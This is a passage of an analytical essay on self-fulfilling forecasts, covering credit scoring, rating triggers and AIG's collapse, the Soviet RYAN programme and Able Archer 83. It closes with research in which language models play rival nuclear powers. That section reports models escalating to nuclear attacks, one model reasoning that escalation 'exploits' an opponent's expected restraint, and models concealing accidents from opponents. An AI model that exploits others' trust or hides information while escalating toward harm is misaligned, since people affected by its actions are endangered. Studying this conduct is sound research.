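Suppose a model estimates taxi drivers' risk of default at 30% when it is really 10%, and the lender rejects anyone above 20%. The lender makes no loans to taxi drivers, so retraining adds no information about them and the estimate stays at 30%. If the model had instead estimated 10% when the true risk was 30%, the lender would have made the loans, lost money and corrected the estimate. Overly pessimistic estimates therefore tend to last longer than overly optimistic ones. The lender would not find the problem by checking the model's accuracy on approved borrowers, since none of them are taxi drivers.

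This is a form of the detection route. It resembles the patrol map example, in which police send every officer to one district and so collect no evidence about the other.

A lender can solve the problem by approving some high-risk applicants at random. It would need around 385 loans to estimate a default rate of about 10% to within three percentage points, with 95% confidence. At $150 each, these loans would put less than $58,000 at risk.

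### A simulation of applicants gaming a score

*Performative Prediction* also includes a credit simulation in which applicants change their data to get a better score. It isn't evidence that high interest rates cause default, though it is easy to mistake for that. Perdomo and colleagues used real loan records from Kaggle, a data science competition website, to fit a model that predicts default. Simulated applicants could then alter some features, such as their number of open credit lines, but not others, such as age.

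Each applicant weighed the benefit of a lower predicted risk against the cost of making a change. The best choice is

x′ = x − εθ,

where x is the original feature, θ is the weight the model gives it, and ε is larger when changes are cheaper. The lender then retrained on the altered data, and the applicants responded again. Retraining settled within a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when it was too large, in line with the convergence theorem.

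The simulation never changed whether a person had defaulted, so no simulated borrower defaulted because of the model. It shows how retraining behaves when people game a score, but it is not evidence about real defaults.

People who respond to a score may also become better borrowers. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (Podimata, 2025) distinguishes gaming from genuine improvement. Opening more credit cards may raise a score without making the borrower any more likely to repay, whereas paying off debts could do both. A published score that leads people to reduce their debts would be a beneficial self-defeating forecast, because it would lower the risk of default it predicted.

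### Two accurate ratings for one company

Rating agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's grade companies and governments by how likely they are to default. Many loan contracts contain rating triggers, clauses that raise the interest rate or give lenders other rights after a downgrade. In a 2002 Moody's survey, 87.5% of firms reported having them. Because of these triggers, an agency's rating affects how likely the borrower is to default.

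*Feedback effects of credit ratings* (Manso, 2013) models how ratings can help cause default. In the model, a company's earnings vary randomly, and it pays more interest when its rating is lower. Its owners keep paying until earnings fall so low that they are better off defaulting. The rating agency, which cares only about accuracy, sets the earnings required for each grade so that each grade corresponds to a fixed range of default probabilities.

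If the agency raises H, the company's rating falls and its interest payments rise, so the owners default sooner and b rises. If b rises, default becomes more likely at any given level of earnings, so the agency has to raise H to stay accurate. Because b and H push each other up, there can be several equilibria in which neither the agency nor the owners want to change, and the ratings are accurate in all of them.

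Suppose a company has a 2% chance of default if it pays 5% interest and a 30% chance if it pays 10%. If a safe rating leads lenders to charge 5% and a risky rating leads them to charge 10%, either rating will be accurate. Manso calls the equilibrium with the highest ratings "soft" and the one with the lowest "tough". In his main numerical example, bankruptcy costs equal about 10% of the company's value in the tough equilibrium and almost nothing in the soft one.

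A small shock can make the soft equilibrium disappear. The rating then drops several grades, or the company defaults immediately, although its business has hardly changed. Analysts call this a credit cliff. Rating triggers do not always create a credit cliff. If earnings change by random percentages and do not tend to return to an average, Manso's model has only one equilibrium, even though interest depends on the rating.

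The agencies have struggled with this circularity. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, S&P explained why its ratings usually ignored triggers: "To lower a rating because we might lower it makes little sense". S&P later accepted that ratings could reflect triggers, and Moody's began testing whether companies could survive their own. Manso objects that a company can fail this test and still be safe in the soft equilibrium, in which case downgrading it would cause an avoidable default.

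His remedy is for each company to pay its rating agency a small fee for as long as the company survives. An agency that put accuracy first would then choose the soft equilibrium over other equilibria with accurate ratings. The fee has to be small compared with the value of the agency's reputation, or it gives the agency a reason to inflate clients' ratings.

Competition between agencies can make this worse. If a contract uses the lower of two ratings, only the tough equilibrium remains, because an agency that becomes pessimistic raises the company's interest payments and so makes its rival's rating inaccurate. Only the soft equilibrium remains if the contract uses the higher rating. In a sample of 50 contracts that Manso cites, 22 used the highest rating, 20 the lowest and 8 an average.

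The model depends on ratings having an effect of their own, which is hard to prove because a downgrade usually coincides with bad news about the company. Manso cites an exception from 2005, when the investment bank Lehman Brothers changed the rules for its bond indices. The change moved some bonds from "high yield" to "investment grade" without any news about the companies, and the bonds gained value. This shows that a label can change what investors will pay, but it doesn't show how many real companies have both a soft and a tough equilibrium.

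Governments can face a similar loop, since investors who fear a default demand higher interest, which makes the debt harder to repay. A country's rating can also affect its companies. *The Real Effects of Credit Ratings* examines one way this happens, through international rules that tie banks' capital requirements to ratings. These requirements rise unevenly as ratings fall, so some downgrades of a government are much more likely than others to change how much capital its banks must hold.

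### AIG's collateral triggers

The American insurer AIG had contracts that required it to provide cash immediately after a ratings downgrade. One of its subsidiaries had sold credit default swaps, which insure bondholders against default, on $78 billion of complex securities backed largely by mortgages and other loans. When the securities lost value, AIG also had to hand over collateral, meaning cash that the buyers held in case AIG could not pay them later.

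*AIG in Hindsight* (McDonald and Paulson, 2014) describes the collateral terms. Goldman Sachs had insured $17.09 billion of securities with AIG and, as long as AIG's rating stayed in the AA range, could demand collateral only for losses above 4%. Merrill Lynch had insured $9.9 billion, with a threshold of 8% that shrank as AIG's rating fell. If losses had already passed 4%, removing Goldman's threshold would make almost $0.7 billion due at once, even if the securities fell no further.

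ThinkAdvisor's *What AIG Said About Ratings In Its Last 10-Q* (2008) quotes AIG's estimate that a downgrade to A1 by Moody's and A+ by S&P would allow demands for up to $13.3 billion in additional collateral. A further downgrade of one grade would add $1.2 billion.

On 15 September 2008, Moody's and Fitch cut AIG's rating by two grades and S&P cut it by three. S&P did so partly because of AIG's "reduced flexibility in meeting additional collateral needs" (Insurance Journal, 2008). The downgrades then increased those needs. McDonald and Paulson report that collateral demands on AIG's credit default swaps rose by $8.6 billion between 12 and 15 September, leaving the company $12.4 billion short of what the swaps' buyers wanted.

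ProPublica's *AIG's Downward Spiral* puts the collateral AIG owed because of the downgrade at $14.5 billion. That equals the sum of AIG's two earlier estimates, so it may be a forecast rather than the actual total. The day after the downgrade, the Federal Reserve agreed to lend AIG $85 billion. The government eventually authorised $182.3 billion in aid, according to GAO's *Review of Federal Reserve System Financial Assistance to American International Group, Inc* (2011).

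It is less clear that AIG would have survived without the downgrade. AIG's *Form 10-K* for 2008 shows that the parent company had $17.6 billion in cash at the start of July. By the second week of September it had about $9 billion, according to the FCIC's *September 2008*, a chapter of the official inquiry into the financial crisis. On 12 September, three days before the downgrade, AIG's treasurer already expected the money to run out within days.

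AIG had also lent out securities in return for cash and invested much of the cash in mortgages. The borrowers could return the securities and demand their money at short notice, and they took back $5.2 billion on 15 September alone. Lehman Brothers had filed for bankruptcy that morning, so that day's demands cannot all be attributed to the downgrade.

AIG's underlying losses were also real. The company had lost $13 billion in the first half of 2008, and some of the securities its executives considered certain to pay in full never did. McDonald and Paulson do not try to judge whether AIG as a whole was solvent. The triggers clearly brought the crisis forward, but there is little sign that they ruined a healthy company. AIG was more like the weak banks that failed in real panics than the sound bank Merton imagined.

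A forecast of the downgrade may also have hurt AIG before the downgrade happened. McDonald and Paulson think the losses AIG announced in August and the prospect of lower ratings led the borrowers of its securities to start withdrawing their cash sooner.

### What carries over to security

Automatic triggers pose the same danger in military warning. If a plan moves troops whenever the warning level reaches a set point, analysts who raise the level to that point also set off the response, whether or not they think it wise. Manso's result about competing agencies suggests a further risk, because a government that always acts on the most alarming of several forecasts is like a company whose contract uses the lowest of several ratings.

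Security forecasts also often can't be checked against outcomes. When police detain a suspect, or a government strikes first, nobody learns whether an attack was coming. Forecasts that are too pessimistic, like the estimate for the taxi drivers, can therefore go uncorrected.

The lender's solution, approving some applicants at random, does not work for forecasts of conflict between states. Comparable crises are too rare, and no government would ignore randomly chosen warnings of attack to see what happened. A hostile state may also want the predicted outcome, whereas a borrower may exaggerate an income but seldom sets out to ruin the lender.

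States also lack the tool that worked best in South Africa, where borrowers repaid more reliably because they believed a lender's promise of better treatment later. The lender had a long record with these customers and a business reason to keep its word, but two governments in a crisis may have no such record with each other and no similar reason to keep their promises.

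## The Soviet computer model that forecast an American nuclear attack

In the 1970s the KGB, the Soviet Union's security and foreign intelligence service, began trying to forecast a surprise American nuclear attack. No such attack had happened, so the KGB could not check its forecasts against past cases, as lenders can check forecasts of default against thousands of past loans. Historians usually call the effort Operation RYAN, after the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack", or VRYAN, which adds the word for "surprise".

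The name RYAN refers to both a computer model and a worldwide search by intelligence officers. The model compared Soviet power with American power and treated a wide enough gap as a sign of danger. Officers abroad looked for indicators, or observable signs, that the United States and its NATO allies were preparing to strike. Many accounts don't distinguish between the two, although the evidence for the search is much better than the evidence for the model.

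Almost everything publicly known about the model comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"*, a 1990 report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The Board, whose members the White House appoints to review intelligence, read hundreds of documents and conducted more than 75 interviews with American and British officials. The US government declassified the report in 2015 but blacked out many of its sources. The Board had not seen the individual data in the model, so its figures are second-hand.

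### A score for Soviet power

According to the Board, the KGB built the model in the mid-1970s and told the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, that it could no longer assess the balance of power without one. The database held about 40,000 weighted elements, covering the military, political and economic factors that Soviet specialists believed had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the state planning committee supplied secret figures on the budget, the labour force, natural resources and currency reserves. The Politburo reportedly received the results monthly.

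The model fixed American power at 100 and gave Soviet power a score on the same scale.

| Soviet score | What it reportedly meant |
|---|---|
| 70 | A comfortable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe from an American first strike |
| 45 | The actual reading in 1984 |
| Below 40 | Dangerous inferiority |

If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military were to tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. The report contains a claim, with its source blacked out, that the Soviet Union would launch a pre-emptive attack within weeks of such a score. But the Board found no sign that the model was connected to military plans, or that the Politburo had ever prepared for a particular score.

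The score measured strength and contained no direct measure of American intentions. The KGB's analysts could use it as a forecast because they assumed that a United States with decisive superiority might be inclined to attack. They therefore counted any fall in the score as a rise in the danger of war.

Suppose the Soviet score starts at 60, American power grows by 4% a year, and Soviet power grows by 1%. The score drops to 45 after about ten years and to 40 after about fourteen. The KGB would then have to warn of a possible attack just because the Soviet economy was growing slowly, even if nobody in Washington had ever considered attacking.

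Unlike a lender, the KGB could not test its premise, because only a war could have shown that 40 was the wrong threshold. The premise also fit poorly with one historical case, since the United States had been the only country with nuclear weapons until 1949 and had not attacked the Soviet Union.

Soviet leaders may still have found the score persuasive. The Board suspected that a numerical model appealed to them because nearly all of them had trained as engineers. Their forces were also vulnerable. American intelligence simulations suggested that after a surprise attack the Soviet Union could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads it needed to achieve its wartime aims. A Soviet planner could therefore have found the military balance alarming without the KGB's computer. The mistake was to treat this vulnerability as evidence that the United States intended to attack.

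The score could in principle have affected its own inputs. A low score might have led the Politburo to buy more weapons. If the United States had armed in response, as the security dilemma predicts, the score would have fallen again. Soviet purchases of military equipment rose by 5 to 10% in 1983, apparently at the expense of civilian goods, but no published evidence connects the increase to the model.

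### The search for indicators

There is much better surviving evidence of the search. The National Security Archive (2018), a Washington research organisation that obtains and publishes secret government records, released the text of two speeches that Yuri Andropov gave to KGB officers in 1981. Andropov, who then headed the KGB and became Soviet leader the next year, told them that their main objective was not to miss an enemy's preparations for a nuclear strike. In February 1983 the KGB sent its stations in NATO countries a list of seven immediate and thirteen longer-term tasks. According to the Board, the stations also had to report every two weeks, even when they had found nothing new, which the KGB had never required before.

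The list eventually grew to 292 indicators. In *Forecasting Nuclear War*, Schaefer, Jones and Fischer describe a copy found in the files of the Stasi, East Germany's security ministry. The list's five parts covered political and military activity, intelligence services, civil defence and the economy. Some indicators were sensible, such as the readiness of missile bases and the movements of the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war. In Jones's view, the full list makes the programme look more rational than the shorter version historians knew before.

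Other entries were much stranger. *The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles, 2020) lists unusually full car parks around the White House, officials suddenly leaving dinners and balls, large blood drives, museums packing up their collections, and the mass slaughter of livestock. KGB officers also had instructions to track movements of gold, jewellery and rare paintings. Fischer, a retired CIA officer, points out that some of these signs reflected how the Soviet bloc itself would have prepared for war. He suspects that the KGB's researchers drew on the German invasion of 1941, when armies needed weeks to mobilise.

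A sign is evidence of a coming attack only if it is more common before attacks than at other times, and there had been no such attacks to learn this from. The length of the catalogue also made false alarms more likely. Suppose each of the 292 indicators has a 2% chance of appearing in any given fortnight for an innocent reason, independently of the others. Even in complete peace, officers would then find about six indicators in an average fortnight, and at least one in 99.7% of fortnights.

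Schaefer and colleagues found no evidence that the KGB or the Stasi had ranked the indicators, given them numerical weights, or decided how many would mean an attack was coming. The Board, by contrast, described a model with 40,000 weighted elements and fixed thresholds. Either the model and the catalogue were separate systems, or one of the two descriptions is wrong.

### Reports that their authors did not believe

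Oleg Gordievsky was a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for British intelligence and fled to Britain in 1985. He described the search as a vicious circle in which officers abroad had to report alarming information "even if they themselves were skeptical of it", and headquarters, alarmed by the reports it had requested, asked for more.

The Board gives examples from the London station, where none of the political officers working on RYAN believed that an attack was close. Two of them complained to their chief that Moscow was mistaken. They thought the station was partly to blame, because it had been sending exaggerated reports to satisfy the demand. In March 1984 the station sent Moscow a British newspaper story about a cruise missile exercise as a top-priority cable "of strategic importance". That month a junior officer sent another urgent message after hearing a BBC report. The station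 also reported a local campaign for blood donors, because it had been told to look for evidence of blood drives, and headquarters praised the report as especially interesting.

This case combines the detection route with the labelling route. The blood drive was real, but no KGB officer would have recorded it without the instruction to look for blood drives. Headquarters then treated the report as support for the fear that had prompted the instruction. KGB field reports usually left out their specific sources, so analysts in Moscow could not easily tell that a secret cable was based on a newspaper item.

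Alarming reports can badly mislead an analyst if officers send them because Moscow expects them. Suppose an analyst in Moscow starts with a one in 1,000 chance that an attack is coming. The analyst assumes that a station will send an alarming report 90% of the time if an attack is coming and 10% of the time if not. Each report then multiplies the odds of an attack by nine, so reports from three stations raise the estimated chance to 42%. But if officers send such reports 90% of the time in either case, the reports contain no information and the chance is still one in 1,000.

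The extent of Moscow's alarm is harder to establish because most of the detail about the circle comes from Gordievsky, who was in London. Some senior officials saw the danger. In August 1984 Lev Shapkin, a deputy head of the KGB's foreign intelligence arm, spoke to the Stasi's spy chief, Markus Wolf, about "the problem of not getting deceived" by the indicators. Wolf later described RYAN as a burdensome waste of time. By mid-1984, according to the Board, KGB officers in London and Moscow felt that the instructions were becoming a ritual.

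Yet the programme was expanding. Schaefer and colleagues report that in July 1984 the KGB created a new division for it, with 300 planned posts. Monthly reports on signs of a surprise attack continued until at least April 1989. One from September 1987 dealt with the elimination of nuclear missiles, though its title referred to indicators of a sudden nuclear attack. A labelling loop of this kind can evidently continue even if nobody in it believes in the danger, because some officers have the job of asking for signs of it and others have the job of supplying them.

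### Able Archer 83

The search alone would have done limited harm. The greater danger was that Soviet commanders would act on their fears, American commanders would respond, and the KGB would then report their response as a sign of attack. That would have been an outcome loop, and a NATO exercise in November 1983 is the closest anyone has come to identifying one.

Relations were already very bad. On 1 September a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. In October the United States invaded Grenada. NATO was also about to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany. According to the official American figure for their range, the missiles could not reach Moscow, but Soviet planners believed they could hit the city with about eight minutes' warning.

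Each autumn NATO ended a long series of exercises with Able Archer, in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons. In the 1983 scenario, the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, had invaded Western Europe. The Board thought two changes from earlier years probably increased Soviet anxiety. NATO was testing new procedures for releasing the weapons, and its imaginary forces moved through every stage from normal readiness to general alert. In its instructions of February 1983, the KGB had warned that a real attack might begin disguised as an exercise. Soviet planners found this easy to imagine because their own war plans included the same trick, and in 1968 they had moved troops into Czechoslovakia under cover of manoeuvres.

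The Soviet military reacted far more strongly to Able Archer than in earlier years. Air units in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert. From 4 to 10 November they stopped all flights except intelligence missions, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. Crews moved nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage sites to the units that would use them. Soviet aircraft also flew more than 36 intelligence missions, many more than during previous Able Archer exercises.

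American commanders knew only part of this at the time. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, then intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe, described what he knew in a January 1989 memorandum, reprinted in *Foreign Relations, 1981–1988, Volume IV*. On the morning of 5 November he read that Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany had been on alert since the evening of the 2nd. Each regiment was to have one squadron armed and ready to take off within 30 minutes, a total of at least 108 aircraft if every regiment obeyed. One squadron had asked to leave off its jamming equipment because of an unexpected problem with weight and balance. Perroots's analysts concluded that it was loading a real war load, with weapons it had never carried before.

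His commander, General Billy Minter, asked whether to raise the readiness of American forces in response. Perroots advised him to watch the situation carefully, because there was too little evidence to justify a real alert. In December, Perroots saw a report that the alert in Poland had included "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". He wrote that he was not sure what he would have advised if he had known this in November.

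The Board called his recommendation "fortuitous, if ill-informed". He did not know about the nuclear preparations, which would have strengthened the case for an American alert. He also did not know that the KGB was searching the world for signs of an American attack. That suggested the Soviet forces were frightened rather than aggressive, and would have strengthened the case against an alert. A better warning system that reported only the nuclear preparations might have made the situation more dangerous.

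Nobody can know what an American alert would have led to. Perroots noted that, according to Gordievsky, analysts in Moscow expected NATO to attack from an alert stage called State Orange, which the exercise was simulating at the time. Soviet forces also regularly practised striking just before an expected NATO nuclear strike because, under their doctrine, whoever fired first would have an overwhelming advantage. Real American preparations could therefore have looked like the attack the KGB had forecast. But American forces stayed at their normal readiness, and the Soviet alert ended within days.

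### How much of the loop was real

In 1984 American intelligence analysts twice concluded that Soviet leaders did not perceive "a genuine danger of imminent conflict", and treated their talk of war as propaganda. The Board thought the analysts were far too confident and wanted them to weigh rival explanations. It judged that some Soviet leaders really had feared an attack and that Able Archer had worried them, though it found the depth of their concern "difficult to gauge".

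Miles, a historian who worked in the archives of former Warsaw Pact countries, rejects the idea that the exercise nearly caused a war. He argues that most versions of the story depend on Gordievsky, directly or indirectly, and that writers have made the evidence seem stronger by citing one another. He also argues that RYAN could not have set off a crisis in 1983 because it was still a research project. The KGB did not finalise its list of indicators until 1986. About a month before the exercise, Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of KGB foreign intelligence, told the Stasi that the fundamental decisions about RYAN had not yet been made.

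His evidence is strong on the computing and the catalogue, but weaker on the search. According to the National Security Archive, Kryuchkov said in the same round of talks that some KGB officers abroad were already reporting every two weeks. The Stasi did not begin systematic collection until 1985, so its files are a poor guide to what Soviet officers were reporting in 1983. The labelling loop that Gordievsky described needed only the instructions, the reports and a receptive headquarters, so it could have run before anyone finished the catalogue.

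The evidence is weakest on whether the computer model influenced the Politburo. The Board itself said it was "not clear" how far the model influenced the leaders' thinking. A 1988 American intelligence estimate said only that the model's results might have added to the sense of urgency at KGB headquarters. Gordievsky had also reported a large computer model that gave numbers and weights to military, economic and psychological factors, but he placed it in the Ministry of Defence. His report supports the existence of something like the model the Board described, but it doesn't show that anyone in power acted on a reading of 45.

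Soviet leaders had many other reasons to be afraid. In the spring of 1983, about 40 American ships took part in a Pacific exercise that simulated all-out war against Soviet forces, and navy aircraft flew a mock bombing run over a Soviet military site. According to a declassified history by the US National Security Agency, such operations "were calculated to induce paranoia, and they did". The FBI noted that some American double agents had given the Soviets material that could suggest plans for a first strike. By Biggs's test for a self-fulfilling prophecy, the model may have made little difference. Even if the KGB had never built it, Soviet forces might well have gone on alert because of the airliner, the missiles, the naval exercises and the memory of 1941.

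Both sides even cite the same remark as evidence. In July 1981 Andropov told the head of the Stasi that the United States was "preparing for war, but it is not willing to start a war". Miles takes this to mean that Andropov did not expect an attack. The National Security Archive, whose version includes Andropov's closing words, "Maybe I am wrong", considers the remark ominous.

The meaning of the November alert is just as uncertain. Miles shows that the Warsaw Pact knew the exercise's script in advance. A Stasi spy at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war, and Soviet listeners believed they would recognise a real order to release nuclear weapons. The Politburo held an emergency session after the airliner was shot down, but its first two meetings after Able Archer dealt mainly with domestic business. By Miles's account, the alert ended on 9 November, the day the exercise moved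 to the use of nuclear weapons. Soviet leaders would hardly have relaxed then if they had feared a disguised attack.

The date the alert ended is disputed. The Board says that it lasted until 11 November, when the exercise also ended, which would remove that part of Miles's argument. His remaining evidence still makes it unlikely that the top leadership believed an attack was imminent, but it explains less well why crews were moving nuclear weapons. Miles attributes the alert partly to the 7 November holiday marking the Bolshevik revolution, and partly to a wish to show NATO that Soviet forces were ready. But according to the Board, the Soviets ordered many of the measures in secret, which makes it less likely that they were meant as a signal. The Board thought that the Soviets might have been preparing a strike of their own, or trying to get ready to retaliate without provoking the attack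 they feared.

Soviet testimony fits a middle position. Viktor Yesin, an officer in the Soviet missile forces, said that his and other nuclear units went on combat alert during the exercise but never came close to launching. He said that he and his colleagues knew NATO was holding an exercise but could not rule out a real strike. On 19 November the defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, wrote in *Pravda*, the party newspaper, that NATO's exercises were becoming hard to distinguish from real preparations for aggression. His claim may have been sincere, propaganda against the new missiles, or both. Several other senior officers later denied that there had been a war scare. They had reasons to deny it, just as Gordievsky had reasons to stress the importance of what he had told the British.

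The National Security Archive, which takes the war scare seriously, accepts that there is no evidence of an imminent Soviet launch. Scholars still cannot freely consult the KGB's archives, and no RYAN report from November 1983 has become public. The available evidence indicates that Soviet intelligence did search for signs of attack, that its reports exaggerated them, and that there was an unusual military alert. It does not show that the reports, let alone the computer, caused the alert.

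Fear of war may also have had a calming effect. On 18 November 1983, a week after the exercise, President Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so paranoid about being attacked that someone ought to tell them nobody in Washington intended it. Six days later the Politburo decided that Soviet forces would not shoot down the next foreign aircraft that strayed into their airspace. Schaefer and colleagues think it plausible that the anxieties RYAN had encouraged helped turn the Soviet Union towards disarmament under Mikhail Gorbachev. If so, the forecast of an American attack was partly self-defeating, but the evidence for this is at least as weak as the evidence that the forecast nearly started a war.

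## Language models that forecast an opponent in simulated crises

Several research teams now run simulated crises in which large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, play the rival governments. Researchers can repeat a simulation as often as they like with different intelligence reports to see whether the outcome changes, which is impossible for a real crisis such as the Soviet alert of November 1983. The models write out their reasoning, so researchers can record each forecast next to the action that followed it. These games show how the models behave under invented rules, but they are weaker evidence about real governments, even those that take advice from such models.

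Much of this work builds on *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, by Rivera and colleagues (2024). *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, by Elbaum and Panter (2025), describes its design. In each game, a single model played eight nations, which chose from 27 possible actions over 14 simulated days. Rivera and colleagues tested five models from three starting points: a neutral one, an invasion and a cyber-attack. Every model escalated at first, even from the neutral start, and none de-escalated during a game.

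### A forecast before every move

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026), a professor of strategy at King's College London, had language models lead two invented nuclear powers and state a forecast before each move. The powers loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

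Each turn had three steps. The model first assessed the crisis, its opponent's honesty and its own forecasting skill. It then predicted the opponent's action and stated its confidence in that prediction. Finally, it chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match, and explained how the action fitted the forecast. The program passed the text from each step to the next.

Both sides moved at the same time, so a forecast could not affect the move it predicted. But it could affect the forecaster's own action, which the opponent saw before its next move. A self-fulfilling loop in this game therefore needed at least two turns.

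The models chose from 30 actions. Each action had a score, hidden from the models, that ranged from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. All-out conventional war scored 100 and a single battlefield nuclear strike 450. The side with the higher score gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won the game. The rules therefore rewarded a model for escalating further than its opponent, even if fear played no part in its choice.

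### How accurate the forecasts were

The table gives the errors in points on this scale.

| Model | Average error | Average bias | Forecasts within 50 points | Forecasts at least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 6 too high | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 43 too low | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | 55 too high | 51% | 8% |

The scale makes these figures hard to interpret, because the actions are close together at the bottom and far apart at the top. A forecaster who expects a diplomatic protest and gets strikes deep inside the country is wrong by 87 points, which is less than the gap between one action and the next near the top. The order is also odd, since threatening to destroy cities (850) scores higher than carrying out several nuclear strikes (725).

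On average, Gemini predicted more aggression than it faced, and Payne suggests that this may explain its aggressive replies. If so, its forecasts were working through the outcome route. But Gemini would also overpredict aggression if it tended to write about extreme moves, both when predicting its opponent's actions and when choosing its own.

### Fear of a first strike

One scenario resembles the fear behind Operation RYAN. Before either side has made a move, each receives a warning that the other is preparing a massive nuclear strike and may launch within hours, that whoever strikes first will probably survive, and that hesitating means annihilation.

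Payne quotes Claude at three points in a game against Gemini. On turn 1 Claude wrote that its intelligence had "significant gaps" and that acting on it "could trigger the very nuclear exchange I'm trying to prevent". It returned all its forces to their pre-crisis positions, and Gemini responded by de-escalating. On turn 4 Claude described the crisis as a possible case of Jervis's spiral and again chose to de-escalate. By turn 7 it was threatening an "immediate and overwhelming response" to any nuclear launch. It gradually escalated further than Gemini would, and won by the full five points.

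Claude discounted the warning, and the early turns were calm. That fits the idea that believing the warning would have been dangerous, but one game cannot show what Gemini would have done if Claude had acted on it. Claude's caution did not lead to a settlement, since Claude later won by escalating.

In a game between Gemini and GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 signalled a "Final Nuclear Warning" for three turns while gradually increasing its actual use of nuclear weapons. On turn 4 Gemini concluded that these signals were hiding preparations for an all-out attack and that "the window for preemptive action is closing". It then launched an all-out attack, the only time in the tournament that a model deliberately chose one. GPT-5.2 had gone no higher than a final warning. Gemini had evidence for its forecast, because GPT-5.2 was already using nuclear weapons, but after the attack nobody could learn whether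 the forecast was right.

In another game between the same two models, Gemini forecast a nuclear threat on turn 5, but noted that GPT-5.2's habit of "crying wolf" might conceal a real strike. GPT-5.2 did choose a threat, another final warning, but a random accident turned it into an all-out attack. Payne counts the forecast as a disastrous misjudgement because of that attack, although Gemini had predicted the right kind of move.

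### Accidents that looked deliberate

Payne added accidents to imitate technical failures and unauthorised actions. Any nuclear action, even an announcement that nuclear weapons were under consideration, had a 5% to 15% chance of escalating one to three steps up the ladder. There were 46 accidents across 18 of the 21 games. Only the side that suffered an accident knew about it. The instructions prompted models to consider telling their opponents, but none did.

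Opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. After one of Claude's accidents, GPT-5.2 wrote that Claude had a "consistent escalation bias". Payne compares this to the well-known human error of explaining other people's behaviour by their character rather than their circumstances. Assuming intent was usually reasonable, since only about one action in 14 was an accident. But a single accident could make an opponent look hostile for much of the game. Each model saw its opponent's last five turns, and a nuclear action far beyond the opponent's stated intention could stay in the record for ten turns or more.

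The rules also seem to contain a small self-fulfilling forecast. The models assessed the risk of miscalculation when they made their forecasts, and the chance of an accident was 5% if they rated that risk low, 10% if medium and 15% if high. A model that rated the risk high therefore made an accident three times as likely as one that rated it low. This effect comes from the program and is not evidence of how the models reason.

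*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on an online forum, objects that the accidents could only make actions more aggressive. Accidents caused two of the three all-out nuclear attacks in the tournament. Payne acknowledges that GPT-5.2 had chosen a less severe action both times, but elsewhere describes it as willing to launch an all-out attack.

According to the critique, press coverage exaggerated the results. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) also mention the "alarming headlines" that such experiments have produced. The best-known figure is 95%, which King's College London's press release, *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, gives as the share of scenarios in which models threatened nuclear strikes. Payne's paper gives the same figure for the share of games with battlefield nuclear use, but that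 count includes every action scoring 450 or more, including two that are only threats.

### How opponents answered nuclear threats

In Payne's simulations, nuclear threats were an unreliable way to make an opponent back down. The opponent de-escalated after 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions, most of which were signals and threats. After actions scoring 450 or more, it de-escalated in 18% of cases according to the paper's text and 14% (4 of 28) according to one of its tables.

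These figures do not show that the threats provoked anyone. The remaining 75% includes opponents who carried on as before, and Payne does not report how often opponents de-escalated after ordinary moves. If that rate was also 25%, nuclear threats made no difference. If it was higher, they made de-escalation less likely, and if it was lower, they made it more likely. The scoring also discouraged retreat, because a side that de-escalated while its opponent did not would lose territory. Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, and no model ever chose one.

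### Losing by expecting restraint

Underestimating aggression hurt a model's results, as did mistakenly expecting an attack. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its matches against the other models. It tended to predict less aggression than it met, and it signalled restraint and then followed through. Its opponents learned that they could safely escalate further.

Some models took advantage of an opponent's expectation of restraint. In *Shall we play a game?*, a short account of the study, Payne (2026) quotes Claude reasoning that its opponent probably expected restraint and that a dramatic escalation "exploits that miscalculation". A forecast of calm can therefore be self-defeating if the opponent guesses that the forecaster is relying on it.

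Deadlines reversed the results. GPT-5.2 won six of its eight deadline games against the other models, and its average action rose from 78 points to 200. In one 12-turn game, Claude led by about four points on turn 11 and took GPT-5.2's unfulfilled threats as a sign that its resolve was weakening. Claude forecast that GPT-5.2 would carry out a nuclear demonstration, such as a test explosion. GPT-5.2 instead threatened Claude's cities and won outright.

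Gemini made a similar mistake on turn 19 of a 20-turn game, forecasting an all-out conventional attack when GPT-5.2 was about to order several nuclear strikes. An accident then turned those strikes into an attack on cities. GPT-5.2's reasoning on that turn contains the study's clearest link between a forecast and an escalation. It forecast an "expanded nuclear move" by Gemini and called its own strikes a "matching move". But it also wrote that it was losing on territory with almost no time left, which would have been a reason to escalate regardless of its forecast.

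The effect of the deadlines is uncertain. Payne built them into particular scenarios, some of which also threatened the player with annihilation or the overthrow of its government, so the stakes changed along with the time limit. With only 21 games, a few unusual ones could also account for much of the difference between models.

### Asking the same question five times

A single game does not show whether a model would make the same choice again. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested this by asking eight models every question five times, with the answer options in random order. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, and the researchers varied the country and wording to produce 9,514 prompts. The models gave about 380,000 responses.

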